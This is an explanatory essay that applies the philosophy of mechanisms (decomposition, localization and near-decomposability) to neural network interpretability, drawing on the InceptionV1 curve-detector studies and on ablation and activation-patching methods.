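# Decomposition and Localization in Neural Networks: Finding Mechanisms and Deciding What Counts as a Component

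## What decomposition and localization are and what they assume

Decomposition and localization are two procedures for explaining how a complex system works. Decomposing a system means breaking what it does into simpler operations, or breaking the system itself into parts. Localizing an operation means assigning it to the part or parts that carry it out. Biochemists used these procedures to explain how cells get energy from food, and neuroscientists have tried for two centuries to explain speech with them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, now apply them to language models and image classifiers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large collection of numbers, which are set by an automatic training process, not a programmer. Researchers therefore have to study the finished network to learn how it works,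 much as biologists study an organism.

The standard account of decomposition and localization comes from *Discovering Complexity*, by the philosophers of science Bechtel and Richardson, who drew it from the history of cell biology, neuroscience and genetics. They describe both procedures as ways to discover mechanisms.

### Mechanisms and their parts

In this literature, a phenomenon is a regular behaviour that needs explaining, such as the heart pumping blood or yeast fermenting sugar, and a mechanism is what produces it. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organized to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of its examples is how nerve cells pass signals. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell,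 changing its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Organization matters as much as either, since the same two cells could not pass on the signal if they were too far apart for diffusion. If someone describes a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow has to stand for an activity they can name, or the explanation is incomplete.

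Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism in nearly the same way in *Explanation*, as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organization. They prefer "operation" to "activity" because an operation usually acts on something, as an enzyme acts on the molecule it changes. A mechanism's parts can be active, like the heart's contracting chambers, or passive, like the blood they move. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also distrust describing a mechanism as a process that runs from start to finish, because this encourages people to see a linear sequence and overlook how the mechanism continually responds to a larger mechanism around it.

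A component of a mechanism is a working part, meaning a part that contributes an operation. In an example that Bechtel and Abrahamsen borrow from the philosopher Carl Craver, one could dice any system into cubes, but no individual cube would do anything that helps explain the phenomenon. A phenomenon can also depend on things that are not part of its mechanism. Yeast ferments only when glucose is present and oxygen is absent, but the absence of oxygen is a circumstance in which the mechanism runs, not one of its parts. Components are much harder to identify when nobody knows beforehand what the operations are.

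### Two decompositions and the link between them

A functional decomposition breaks what a system does into simpler operations. Biochemists studying how cells break down glucose could describe a sequence of reactions, each making a small change such as removing hydrogen or adding water, before they knew which enzyme drove each step. A structural decomposition divides the system itself into parts. In 1952 the cell biologist George Palade saw under the electron microscope that the inner membrane of the mitochondrion, a small body inside the cell, has many folds, years before anyone knew what the folds were for.

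Localization matches operations to the parts where they occur. In cellular respiration, for example, the first breakdown of glucose happens in the cell's fluid, the citric acid cycle in the interior of the mitochondrion, and the last stage, which yields most of the usable energy, on the folds of the mitochondrion's inner membrane.

Linking a structure to a definite operation is also evidence that the structure is real. For decades biologists suspected that the Golgi apparatus, a structure visible in stained cells, was an artefact of the staining. Palade argued this in 1949 with Albert Claude, and the two produced lookalike structures from materials similar to the stains. Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi region, where the cell packs them for export. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report that this finding ended serious doubts about the Golgi apparatus.

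In *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, which explains Bechtel and Richardson's view to students of the brain, Petri Ylikoski matches the two decompositions to two directions of research. Top-down researchers start with a capacity and work out what subtasks it requires, while bottom-up researchers start with the parts and work out what each of them does. Neither makes much progress alone. Many different sets of operations could produce the same behaviour, so top-down researchers need facts about the parts to rule some of them out. Anatomists, in turn, need a theory of the task to know what to look for.

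The simplest hypothesis is a direct localization, which assigns a whole capacity to a single part, as when people speak of a "centre" for language or for fear. Bechtel and Richardson object that direct localizations are often false and that even a true one explains little, because it identifies which part produces the effect but not how the part does so. A complex localization breaks the capacity into subtasks, and these into operations, until the operations are simple enough to match parts that researchers can identify independently.

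Complex localization requires each component to have its own function, one that makes sense when one studies the component apart from the rest. It is more permissive than its critics tend to suppose. As Ylikoski points out, a component need not be one continuous region or be devoted to a single task, and the processing need not follow a single sequence.

Bechtel and Richardson call decomposition and localization heuristics, a term they take from Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems. A heuristic is a shortcut through a space of possibilities too large to search. It relies on an assumption about the problem, which makes it efficient but also makes it systematically wrong wherever the assumption is false. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Blind search would take about fifty billion billion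 trials on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief can solve the dials one at a time in about five hundred trials. This works only because the dials are independent. If the correct setting of one dial changed with the positions of the others, a thief who worked dial by dial would fail and might take a long time to work out why.

This is also why researchers should start with hypotheses that are too simple. A simple hypothesis can fail in only a few ways, so researchers learn more from its failure than from the failure of a complicated one, where they can't tell which assumption was wrong.

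### Speech and Broca's area

The history of research on speech shows the heuristics at work. In the early nineteenth century, Franz Joseph Gall assigned mental faculties to separate "organs" in the brain and claimed to read their size from bumps on the skull. Pierre Flourens responded with experiments, mostly on birds. According to the medical history journal Hektoen International (2021), he concluded that the cortex "functions as an indivisible whole". Gall's method of reading skulls was rightly discredited, but his more general idea that different regions of the cortex do different things survived.

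In 1861 the Paris surgeon Paul Broca examined a patient named Leborgne, known in the hospital as "Tan" because he could say little else. Leborgne died soon afterwards, and Broca found damage the size of an egg on the left side of his frontal lobe. *Localization Theory Revived*, a textbook account of the case, places the centre of the damage very near the spot where Gall had put verbal memory. But the damage was extensive and Leborgne had developed other symptoms, so Broca could assign speech to the centre only by assuming that the decay had begun there and spread. He knew this evidence was weak and waited for more cases, which came. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig supported the general thesis with experiments on movement in animals, which *The birth of localization theory* (2010) treats as the demonstration that localization was right.

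Broca's direct localization of speech did not last long. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but made little sense and understood little of what others told them. Their brain damage was further back, in the temporal lobe. Speech therefore could not be a single capacity located in one place. Wernicke split it into a store of the sounds of words, a store of the movements that produce them, and a pathway between the two, each with its own location. This complex localization predicted, as the simpler one could not, that damage to the pathway alone should spoil repetition but leave both speech and understanding fairly good.

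Wernicke's scheme has also needed revision. Its anatomy is out of date, and damage to Broca's area correlates only weakly with Broca's aphasia. Clinicians diagnose the disorder from a patient's performance on language tests, not from the site of the lesion, so a patient can have either the damage or the disorder without the other. Brain scans showed that grammatically difficult sentences activate Broca's area more than easy ones do, which for a time made it a candidate for the region that handles syntax. Researchers still disagree about what the area does.

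It seems fairer to judge this history by what each failure taught than to read it as a record of failure, as critics of localization do. Wernicke's patients showed that "speech" was too coarse a description of the task, and the later problems suggest that "producing speech" and "understanding speech" are too coarse as well. Sometimes researchers have to redefine the phenomenon itself, a possibility that *Discovering Complexity* (1993) covers in a chapter called "Reconstituting the Phenomena". But if researchers treat every failed localization as a reason to decompose further, no result could ever show that the system cannot be decomposed. Ylikoski accepts that repeated failure should eventually make researchers doubt the assumption behind the method, but gives no rule for when.

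### Near-decomposability

That assumption, near-decomposability, also comes from Simon. A system is nearly decomposable when the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than the interactions between them. Simon concluded that each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run it depends on them only through some aggregate of what they do.

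Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after some hours the temperature is uniform within each room but still differs between rooms. After some days the whole building is at one temperature.

A small version shows how this works. Take two rooms with two cubicles each. Call the temperatures x₁ and x₂ in the first room and x₃ and x₄ in the second. Heat flows between cubicles of the same room at a rate of 1 per degree of difference, and between cubicles of different rooms at a rate of 0.01. The temperatures then obey dx/dt = Ax, with

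```
        −1.02    1       0.01    0.01
A   =    1      −1.02    0.01    0.01
         0.01    0.01   −1.02    1
         0.01    0.01    1      −1.02
```

The first row is shorthand for dx₁/dt = (x₂ − x₁) + 0.01(x₃ − x₁) + 0.01(x₄ − x₁). The large off-diagonal numbers are all in two square blocks, one for each room. Simon calls a matrix with this pattern nearly decomposable.

In the solution to the equations, temperatures even out much faster within a room than between rooms. The temperature difference between a room's two cubicles shrinks as e^(−2.02t), so it halves about every 0.34 units of time. The difference between the two rooms' average temperatures shrinks as e^(−0.04t), so it halves about every 17 units.

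The cubicles now start at 100, 60, 30 and 10 degrees. An investigator who knows only the first room and treats it as isolated would calculate x₁ = 80 + 20e^(−2t). The true value is x₁ = 50 + 30e^(−0.04t) + 20e^(−2.02t). The last column below shows what would happen if the coupling between rooms were as strong as the coupling within them.

| Time | x₁ predicted from the first room alone | True x₁, coupling between rooms 0.01 | True x₁, coupling between rooms 1 |
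|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 50.9 |
| 20 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 50.5 | 50.0 |

With weak coupling, the investigator's prediction is off by about one degree at time 1, when most of the temperature differences inside the room have evened out. Studying one room has therefore revealed how that room works. By time 20 the prediction is badly wrong, but the investigator can correct it using only the second room's average temperature, without knowing how heat is spread inside that room. If m₁ and m₂ are the average temperatures of the two rooms, then dm₁/dt = 0.02(m₂ − m₁). The correction is exact in this symmetrical example and would be a good approximation with uneven weak links.

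With strong coupling, the same investigator is wrong by thirty degrees at time 0.5, and the first room no longer behaves as if it were alone, even over short runs. The investigator therefore can't study a part in isolation. More important for what follows, the dynamics no longer give any reason to divide the system into these parts rather than others. When all the couplings equal 1, nothing in the equations groups x₁ with x₂ rather than with x₃.

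Simon admits that very few of all conceivable matrices are nearly decomposable, but he gives a reason to expect real systems to be: complex things form much faster when they are built from stable subassemblies. He imagines two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts each. One builds in units of ten parts that hold together when he puts them down, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. If an interruption comes about once in every hundred parts, the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon also suggests that complex systems that aren't nearly decomposable may escape our understanding, in which case the long list of successes in biology partly reflects which systems biologists were able to explain.

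Andreas Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, argues that researchers should abandon the assumption for minds and brains. One reason is that functions and structures do not match one to one, since scattered structures may share a function and one structure may serve several. That is true of the brain, but it counts against direct localization and leaves complex localization mostly unaffected. Schierwagen's better argument is that components may depend on their context. Localization identifies a property of the whole system with a property of one component, which works only if the component keeps its properties when separated from the system. Parts that have evolved together and interact strongly and nonlinearly may not keep them, and it may be unclear which subsystems are the proper ones. The strongly coupled rooms are a toy case of this. But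 the argument supports Schierwagen's conclusion only with the further premise that the brain is such a system. Ylikoski's view that only repeated attempts at mechanistic explanation can settle the matter seems right for brains, and there is no obvious reason why neural networks should be different.

### What a neural network consists of

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a small calculation with only a loose resemblance to a nerve cell. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ the result is

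a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

This result is the neuron's activation. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of zero has an activation of 5 on the inputs (3, 1) and 0 on the inputs (1, 3). Weights are fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

Many layers in image networks are convolutional, meaning that they slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the whole image and perform the same computation at every position. Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026) applies the philosophy of mechanisms to explainable AI and describes such a network in Machamer, Darden and Craver's terms. The input image and the initial parameters are the set-up, convolution and the other transformations are the intermediate activities,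 and the finishing condition is a list of probabilities, one for each kind of object the network can identify.

Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list runs through the whole network, and researchers call it the residual stream. A layer does not replace the list. It reads the current values, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer works in two steps:

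x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + (output of a block of neurons)

The block of neurons works on each token's list separately, while attention heads move information between tokens. For a given token, a head scores every token it may draw on (in most language models, the token itself and those before it) and turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. It uses these proportions as weights to average information from those tokens, then adds a transformed version of that average to the given token's stream. A layer has many heads, which run in parallel, each with its own weights.

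All of this is architecture. Engineers chose the number of layers and heads, the length of the list and the form of every equation, and they can read these choices off the program. They did not choose the values of the weights, which start out random. Training runs the network on many examples, measures the error of its output and repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Before training, a transformer produces gibberish even if its architecture is right. Two copies of the same architecture, one trained on French novels and the other on computer code, acquire different abilities. So the architecture cannot by itself explain why a network can do one thing and not another. The explanation must lie in what training did to the weights. Researchers use decomposition and localization to study this learned structure.

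Researchers studying a neural network have far better access to it than Broca had to the brain. They can read every weight and activation exactly, change any of them, and run the network again. The architecture also provides a structural decomposition into layers, heads and neurons, but these parts may not match the components that carry out the network's functions. Rabiza notes that it is often unclear what a single neuron contributes to the network's behaviour, even though its arithmetic is simple, and that the circuits researchers have identified in image networks formed during training rather than being built in as modules.

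Simon's argument about watchmakers also does not carry over in any simple way. Training adjusts all the weights at once, from the first step to the last, rather than assembling the network from subassemblies that were already stable on their own. The architecture sets few boundaries within the network. In an ordinary layer, every neuron can draw on every activation of the previous layer, and in a transformer, every head and every block of neurons adds its output to the same stream, which all later ones read. If a trained network has anything like distinct parts, they must lie in the pattern of the learned weights and in the activations those weights produce.

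## Applying the heuristics to a trained image network

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should search a trained network for its parts the way biologists search an organism. Their main evidence is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, in which a team at OpenAI worked out how the network detects curves and then rebuilt the detector by hand. Rabiza uses the same study to make a similar argument and defends it against philosophers who doubt that a neural network is a mechanism.

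### The argument for studying networks as organisms

Kästner and Crook begin by complaining that explainable AI researchers have mostly built separate tools for separate questions. The well-known tool LIME fits a simple model to a single decision to show which aspects of the input most influenced it. Other tools show people what they would have had to change to get a different decision. Kästner and Crook think these tools do their own jobs well. But the tools don't reveal how a network turns inputs into outputs, so they are little help in predicting what it will do with untested inputs.

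CLIP is a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label that says "phone" on an apple, CLIP can classify the apple as a phone. A tool that shows which part of the image was influential would highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons in the model that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake much easier to understand and predict.

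Nobody can test a network on every possible input, so anyone who wants assurance about new inputs needs to know how training has organized the network. Biologists face the same task with organisms, and they look for patterns, decompose and localize, experiment on the parts and try to rebuild the whole. Kästner and Crook compare these research strategies, not brains and networks themselves, and their main concern is coordinating methods. Electrodes on the scalp measure electrical potentials but can't show the brain's structure, so a neuroscientist has to combine them with other instruments. Kästner and Crook argue that the outputs of separate explainability tools likewise remain unconnected until someone uses them together to test a hypothesis about how the system works.

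This is a good argument for trying the strategy, but it gives no reason to expect success. Kästner and Crook need a case in which it worked to provide that reason.

Rabiza argues for the same strategy from the philosophy of mechanisms, and adds that mechanisms are nested. A developer who wants to fix an error can ask for an explanation in terms of individual weights, while a user can ask for a coarser one of the same network. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argued that a map of a program's subcomponents is of little use when they are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons. Rabiza replies that researchers can look for larger units.

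Both papers call these units "epistemically relevant elements", a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to people who don't know these elements. For Kästner and Crook, such an element is any robust pattern that underlies or maintains the system's behaviour and matters to what someone wants to know about it. It can be a neuron, a layer, a circuit, or a pattern of activity spread over many neurons. Kästner and Crook keep the term broad because the units of the architecture may not match the components. Deciding beforehand that the parts must be neurons would assume an answer to the question under study.

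The breadth is also a drawback, because an epistemically relevant element need not be a component. Kästner and Crook count circuit motifs among their elements. A motif is an arrangement that recurs in several places, such as a set of neurons that detect the same shape at different angles. Knowing about a motif saves a researcher a lot of work, but a motif is not a part that carries out an operation. Finding an epistemically relevant element therefore does not settle what the components are.

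### How the curve study proceeded

InceptionV1 has 22 layers and between five and six million parameters (weights and constants). It sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog, and nobody trained it to detect curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in its fifth convolutional layer that seemed to detect them. Most researchers accepted that early layers detect edges, but many doubted that later neurons detect anything as meaningful as an ear or a face. The team chose curves partly because they fall between the two. Curves are also easy to draw, and these neurons are close enough to the input to trace every connection back to it.

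The first step was feature visualization, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise the activation of one chosen neuron. This resembles training, except that the image changes and the weights stay fixed. The resulting images showed curves, at a different angle for each of the ten neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat this as causal evidence in *Zoom In*, since everything in the image is there because it made the neuron respond more. When the team also rewarded the procedure for producing varied images, it still produced curves.

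Feature visualization only finds what activates a neuron most. A neuron could respond strongly to curves and weakly to something unrelated, so the team also looked at photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, by whether they contained a curve at the angle one of the neurons responds to. Nearly all the photographs that activated the neuron strongly contained curves. The weaker responses were harder to interpret. When the team weighted images by how strongly and how often they activate the neuron, clear and imperfect curves made up only 55 percent of the total. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, and they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed in many of the disputed photographs. Even so, 55 percent is less than one would expect from the name "curve detector", and the case for the name also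 depends on the other evidence.

The researchers next sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families according to what they respond to, such as colour contrasts, lines or curves. This functional decomposition is provisional because the family names are the researchers' own interpretations. The names made the weights easier to interpret. For example, a strong positive weight from a line detector to a curve detector suggests a hypothesis about how the network detects curves, whereas a weight of 0.8 between two numbered neurons means nothing to a person.

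The team then followed the weights backwards. In a convolutional layer, the weighted sum that enters a neuron's ReLU runs over positions as well as earlier neurons:

z = b + Σᵢ Σₚ wᵢₚ aᵢₚ

Here i runs over the neurons of the earlier layer, p runs over the 25 positions of a 5 × 5 grid, aᵢₚ is the activation of neuron i at position p, wᵢₚ is the weight on it, and b is the constant. Each product wᵢₚaᵢₚ is the amount that neuron i at position p adds or subtracts. InceptionV1 actually makes this connection in two stages. The team multiplied the two sets of weights together, which leaves out one ReLU.

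The fourth layer already contains simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues plotted the 25 weights from one of these to a fifth-layer detector at the same angle, and found that the positive weights themselves formed a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The grid below has the same pattern, with made-up numbers:

```
 0  −1  −1  −1   0
−1   0   2   0  −1
 0   2   0   2   0
 2   0  −1   0   2
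 0  −1  −1  −1   0
```

Suppose the earlier detector's activation is 1 at each of the five positions marked 2 and 0 elsewhere. With b = 0, the later neuron's total is 10. If the same arc lies one row higher, the total is −1 and the ReLU turns it into 0, but the same filter applied one position higher detects the shifted arc. The later neuron therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Earlier detectors at the opposite angle have negative weights along the same path, so they suppress the later neuron.

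The team repeated this layer by layer until they reached the input. The first layer contains Gabor filters, small striped patterns of weights that respond to edges at a particular angle. Later layers combine their outputs into rough lines, then into better lines and early curves, and finally into the curve detectors. The whole circuit covers five layers and about 50,000 parameters, roughly one percent of the network. The team could describe it in a few sentences because much of it repeats the same patterns of weights, rotated to match the angle of each detector. The curve detectors feed into neurons in the next layer that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. The team did not understand the role of many small weights.

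### Ruling out a rival hypothesis

Many of the photographs that most strongly activated the neuron Cammarata studied were pictures of clocks. The neurons may therefore detect a limited set of round objects, and curves may appear in the evidence only because those objects have curved edges. Kästner and Crook stress the step of considering this alternative because a researcher who relied only on attractive visualizations could miss it.

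To test it, Cammarata and colleagues drew their own images, as neuroscientists do when they study vision in animals. They varied the angle and curvature of simple arcs and recorded each neuron's response. Some arcs raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, although the images contained no clock or other object. Colouring or filling the shapes made little difference. The team also drew corners to check whether the neurons respond to anything that points the right way. The response to corners was weaker, and it grew as the team rounded them into arcs.

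These results are strong evidence against the clock hypothesis. They also showed that tiny changes in angle or curvature, barely visible to a person, sometimes moved the response by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" is therefore a fair but incomplete summary of what the neurons do.

### What rebuilding the circuit established

Finally, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the circuit in a blank network, setting the weights by hand to follow their account of how each family drives the next. They then showed artificial curves to this network and the original. The handmade neurons' responses came close to those of the originals across a range of sizes and angles.

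Kästner and Crook regard this recomposition as a severe test, a term they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and would very probably have done worse if it were false. Whether the curve study is a severe test depends on the hypothesis. It is one for the hypothesis that the algorithm the team described is enough to detect curves, since someone with only a vague or mistaken idea of the algorithm would probably have failed to produce a working network.

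Another hypothesis is that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm, and rebuilding alone is a much weaker test of that. An engineer who had never seen InceptionV1 might detect curves by a different method and still get similar responses, so similar responses can't show that the methods are the same. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm comes mainly from its weights. Reading the weights showed that they contain the pattern, and rebuilding showed that a pattern of this kind can detect curves. Kästner and Crook's confidence seems justified if it rests on both findings.

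Research on pruning shows the risk of relying on matching performance alone as evidence. Pruning means searching a network for a small subset of connections that can do a task without the rest. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a forum post, cites earlier studies in which similar methods performed well on vision tasks using networks with random weights, so the search had in effect created the ability it was supposed to find. The curve study is less exposed to this problem because the team began with the trained weights and did not search for whatever would match.

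InceptionV1's own curve detectors can mostly handle varied colours and textures, but the rebuilt circuit could not. Some of the connections that the team left out presumably matter for this. The team's explanation therefore covers clean curves better than curves in ordinary photographs. A match on artificial curves also does not show by itself whether the rest of InceptionV1 could use the handmade neurons to classify images.

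Later work found that the list of parts was incomplete. The ten neurons leave gaps at some angles, which the original team attributed partly to other neurons that respond to curves at two different angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which identify directions across many neurons, and found more curve detectors that fill several of these gaps. None of them corresponds to a single neuron. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that all the curve neurons read from one continuous structure in the layer's activity. If this is right, the ten detectors are more like ten measurements of that structure than ten separate parts. The neurons still respond as the original team reported, and the weights between them are still there. But the rebuilding test succeeded with a list that left out some detectors, so success in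 such a test does not show that researchers have found all the parts or divided them correctly.

### Whether a network is a genuine mechanism

A stricter philosopher might object to calling any of this a mechanism. By the standard Rabiza takes from Carl Craver, a complete mechanistic explanation specifies every causally relevant part and operation. A neural network seems unable to meet this standard because it is an abstract specification of a calculation. An ordinary computer simulates its neurons by multiplying large tables of numbers, and only some unusual hardware builds them as physical objects with wires between them. If a curve detector is just a row in such a table, it is hard to see how it could be a working part of a mechanism.

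Rabiza gives two replies. The first is that an account of a network is a mechanism sketch, a term from Craver and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini for a functional explanation that deliberately omits some structural details. The account leaves out what the network runs on but still limits the possibilities, since the hardware must be able to take on enough different states to carry out the computation. For most purposes in explainable AI, the omitted physical details would not help.

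Part of the objection still stands after this reply, since a sketch is by definition incomplete. The reply also has a problem that rarely arises for sketches in biology. When biochemists filled in their sketch of how cells break down glucose, they found enzymes that carried out the individual steps. If someone filled in the sketch of the curve circuit, they would find memory cells and transistors, and the same transistors would compute many different neurons in turn, so the physical details would not show where one curve detector ends and another begins.

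But the first reply can be repaired by considering the network as it runs on a computer. Each activation then exists as a physical state in the computer's memory, and changing that state changes what happens afterwards. These states may be brief and scattered, but a component does not need a fixed or continuous location. The running network is therefore a physical system with interacting parts, and the account of the curve circuit describes it at a coarse level. The repaired reply applies only to the running network, not to its abstract specification.

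The second reply also covers the abstract specification. Rabiza proposes that networks are functional mechanisms, defined by what they are for, which is computing, and not by what they consist of. Piccinini holds that even a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes on a paper tape, has components whose organized activities explain its computations. Rabiza thinks the same is true of a neural network.

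The comparison is weaker than it looks. In the passage Rabiza quotes, Piccinini points out that the tape and the device are by definition things in space and time. The definition of a neural network gives its neurons no location in space. Purpose is a second problem. The engineers gave InceptionV1 as a whole the purpose of classifying images, but they gave the curve detectors no purpose, since they did not know that curve detectors would form. One could reply that training gave the parts functions by keeping whatever reduced the error, much as natural selection gave the heart its function. That may be right, but then we have to distinguish what training kept because it was useful from what came along with it. For example, the curve detectors also respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve. Cammarata and colleagues could not tell whether this helps the network, perhaps by detecting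 fur or the spokes of wheels, or is a side effect of how the detectors work.

The first reply succeeds if it is about running networks, while the second needs an account of how training gives parts their functions. The first is enough for the researchers' everyday work. Olah and colleagues propose that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and this test works whatever philosophers decide about abstract objects. But the objection does identify a real difference from biology. Palade's view of the mitochondrion's folds gave biologists a structural decomposition that did not depend on the functional one, whereas computer hardware provides no such independent check on where a network's learned parts begin and end.

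### From one circuit to a whole network

Kästner and Crook, like Rabiza, accept that success with one small circuit does not guarantee success with a large network. Rabiza compares the ten curve neurons with GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and suggests that mechanistic analysis may in practice remain limited to small subsystems. Even in InceptionV1, Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week to understand the curve family and spent months on it, although they add that a family's main function is usually clear at a glance.

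Curve detectors were also a favourable case. They are close to the input, researchers can draw as many test images as they like, and the rotational symmetry means that an explanation of one detector nearly explains the rest. A neuron deeper in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues explain that such neurons are a serious obstacle because, if a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately.

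Kästner and Crook remain cautiously optimistic. Researchers don't have to inspect every parameter, because patterns recur, and they can automate some of the work. They may not need to explain a network down to its weights to get practical benefits. Findings may also carry over from one network to another, which would save effort. Curve detectors provide some evidence of this. Olah and colleagues saw similar detectors in several other image networks, though they called their evidence anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that the second layer of an image transformer has features that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover all angles. But this too is a simple visual property in an early layer, so it is little evidence of how well findings about more abstract abilities would transfer.

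Kästner and Crook also point out that engineers, unlike biologists, can design what they study to be easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests a version of this idea by training language models in which most weights are zero. The circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same performance. Keeping the circuits readable remains difficult in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

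## Locating a function by removing or replacing parts

Researchers could read an operation from the weights of curve detectors, but few weights in a language model are that easy to interpret. Researchers therefore localize functions mostly by experiment, changing what a part produces while the network runs and measuring the effect on the output.

### Choosing a replacement value

Ablation means removing a part's contribution. Later layers still take input from that part, so the researcher has to supply a replacement value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on another input.

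Zero ablation removes everything a neuron contributes, including what is the same for every question, while mean and resampling ablation remove only what distinguishes one question from another. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9.8 when a question is about France, 10.1 when it is about Sweden, and 10 on average, so its output is mostly the same across questions. On the question about France, zero ablation changes the activation by 9.8, mean ablation by 0.2, and resampling from the question about Sweden by 0.3. If zero ablation ruins the answer and resampling does not, the network depends on the neuron's usual output, but there is no evidence that it depends on this neuron for information about France.

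Another drawback of zero ablation, which Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), is that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a neuron's activation was close to 10 throughout training, setting it to zero puts the network in a state that it never normally reaches, so the resulting damage is poor evidence of what the neuron normally does. An average can also be a value that the neuron never produces. For example, a neuron with an activation of 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the rest has an average of 5. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, some researchers therefore prefer resampling, which always uses a value that the part really produces. But the resampled value comes from a different input than the other parts' activations, so it can be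 inconsistent with them.

### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching is a more controlled form of replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the same network. The clean run uses a prompt on which the network shows the behaviour. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt that lacks the information the behaviour depends on. The patched run uses one of these prompts, but the researcher overwrites one part's activation with its value from the other run. The rest of the network then continues as usual.

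In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", which leads to "Paris". To measure the result, researchers use the scores, called logits, that a language model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The margin m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a competing one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". When a researcher copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, the share of the behaviour that it restores is

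(m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

If the margin is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, then patching the part restores 6/8, or 75 percent, of the difference.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which parts patching can find. Both prompts above are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so patching between them finds parts that process the landmark's identity. Patching between the English prompt and an Italian one would find parts that process the language. Parts that do the same thing on both prompts do not show up, however important they are. For example, if the prompts are about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden led, patching can find the parts that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that make the answer a country.

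Researchers can patch in either direction. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the part is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests differ. In this circuit, parts A and B feed a third part, C, and only C affects the output. Each part is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The circuit computes either C = A AND B, which needs both inputs, or C = A OR B, which needs only one.

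| Experiment | A | B | Output if C = A AND B | Output if C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean run with A corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0: finds A | 1: misses A |
| Corrupted run with A restored | 1 | 0 | 0: misses A | 1: finds A |

The results for B are the same, and both directions always find C. A researcher who only corrupts clean runs will therefore miss parts that can substitute for each other, and one who only restores corrupted runs will miss parts that must work together.

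A part that is "sufficient" in this sense may still depend on earlier parts. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", although the head is just as necessary, because that activation already contains the result of the head's work. To separate such steps, researchers use path patching, which changes what one part sends to one other part without changing what it sends elsewhere.

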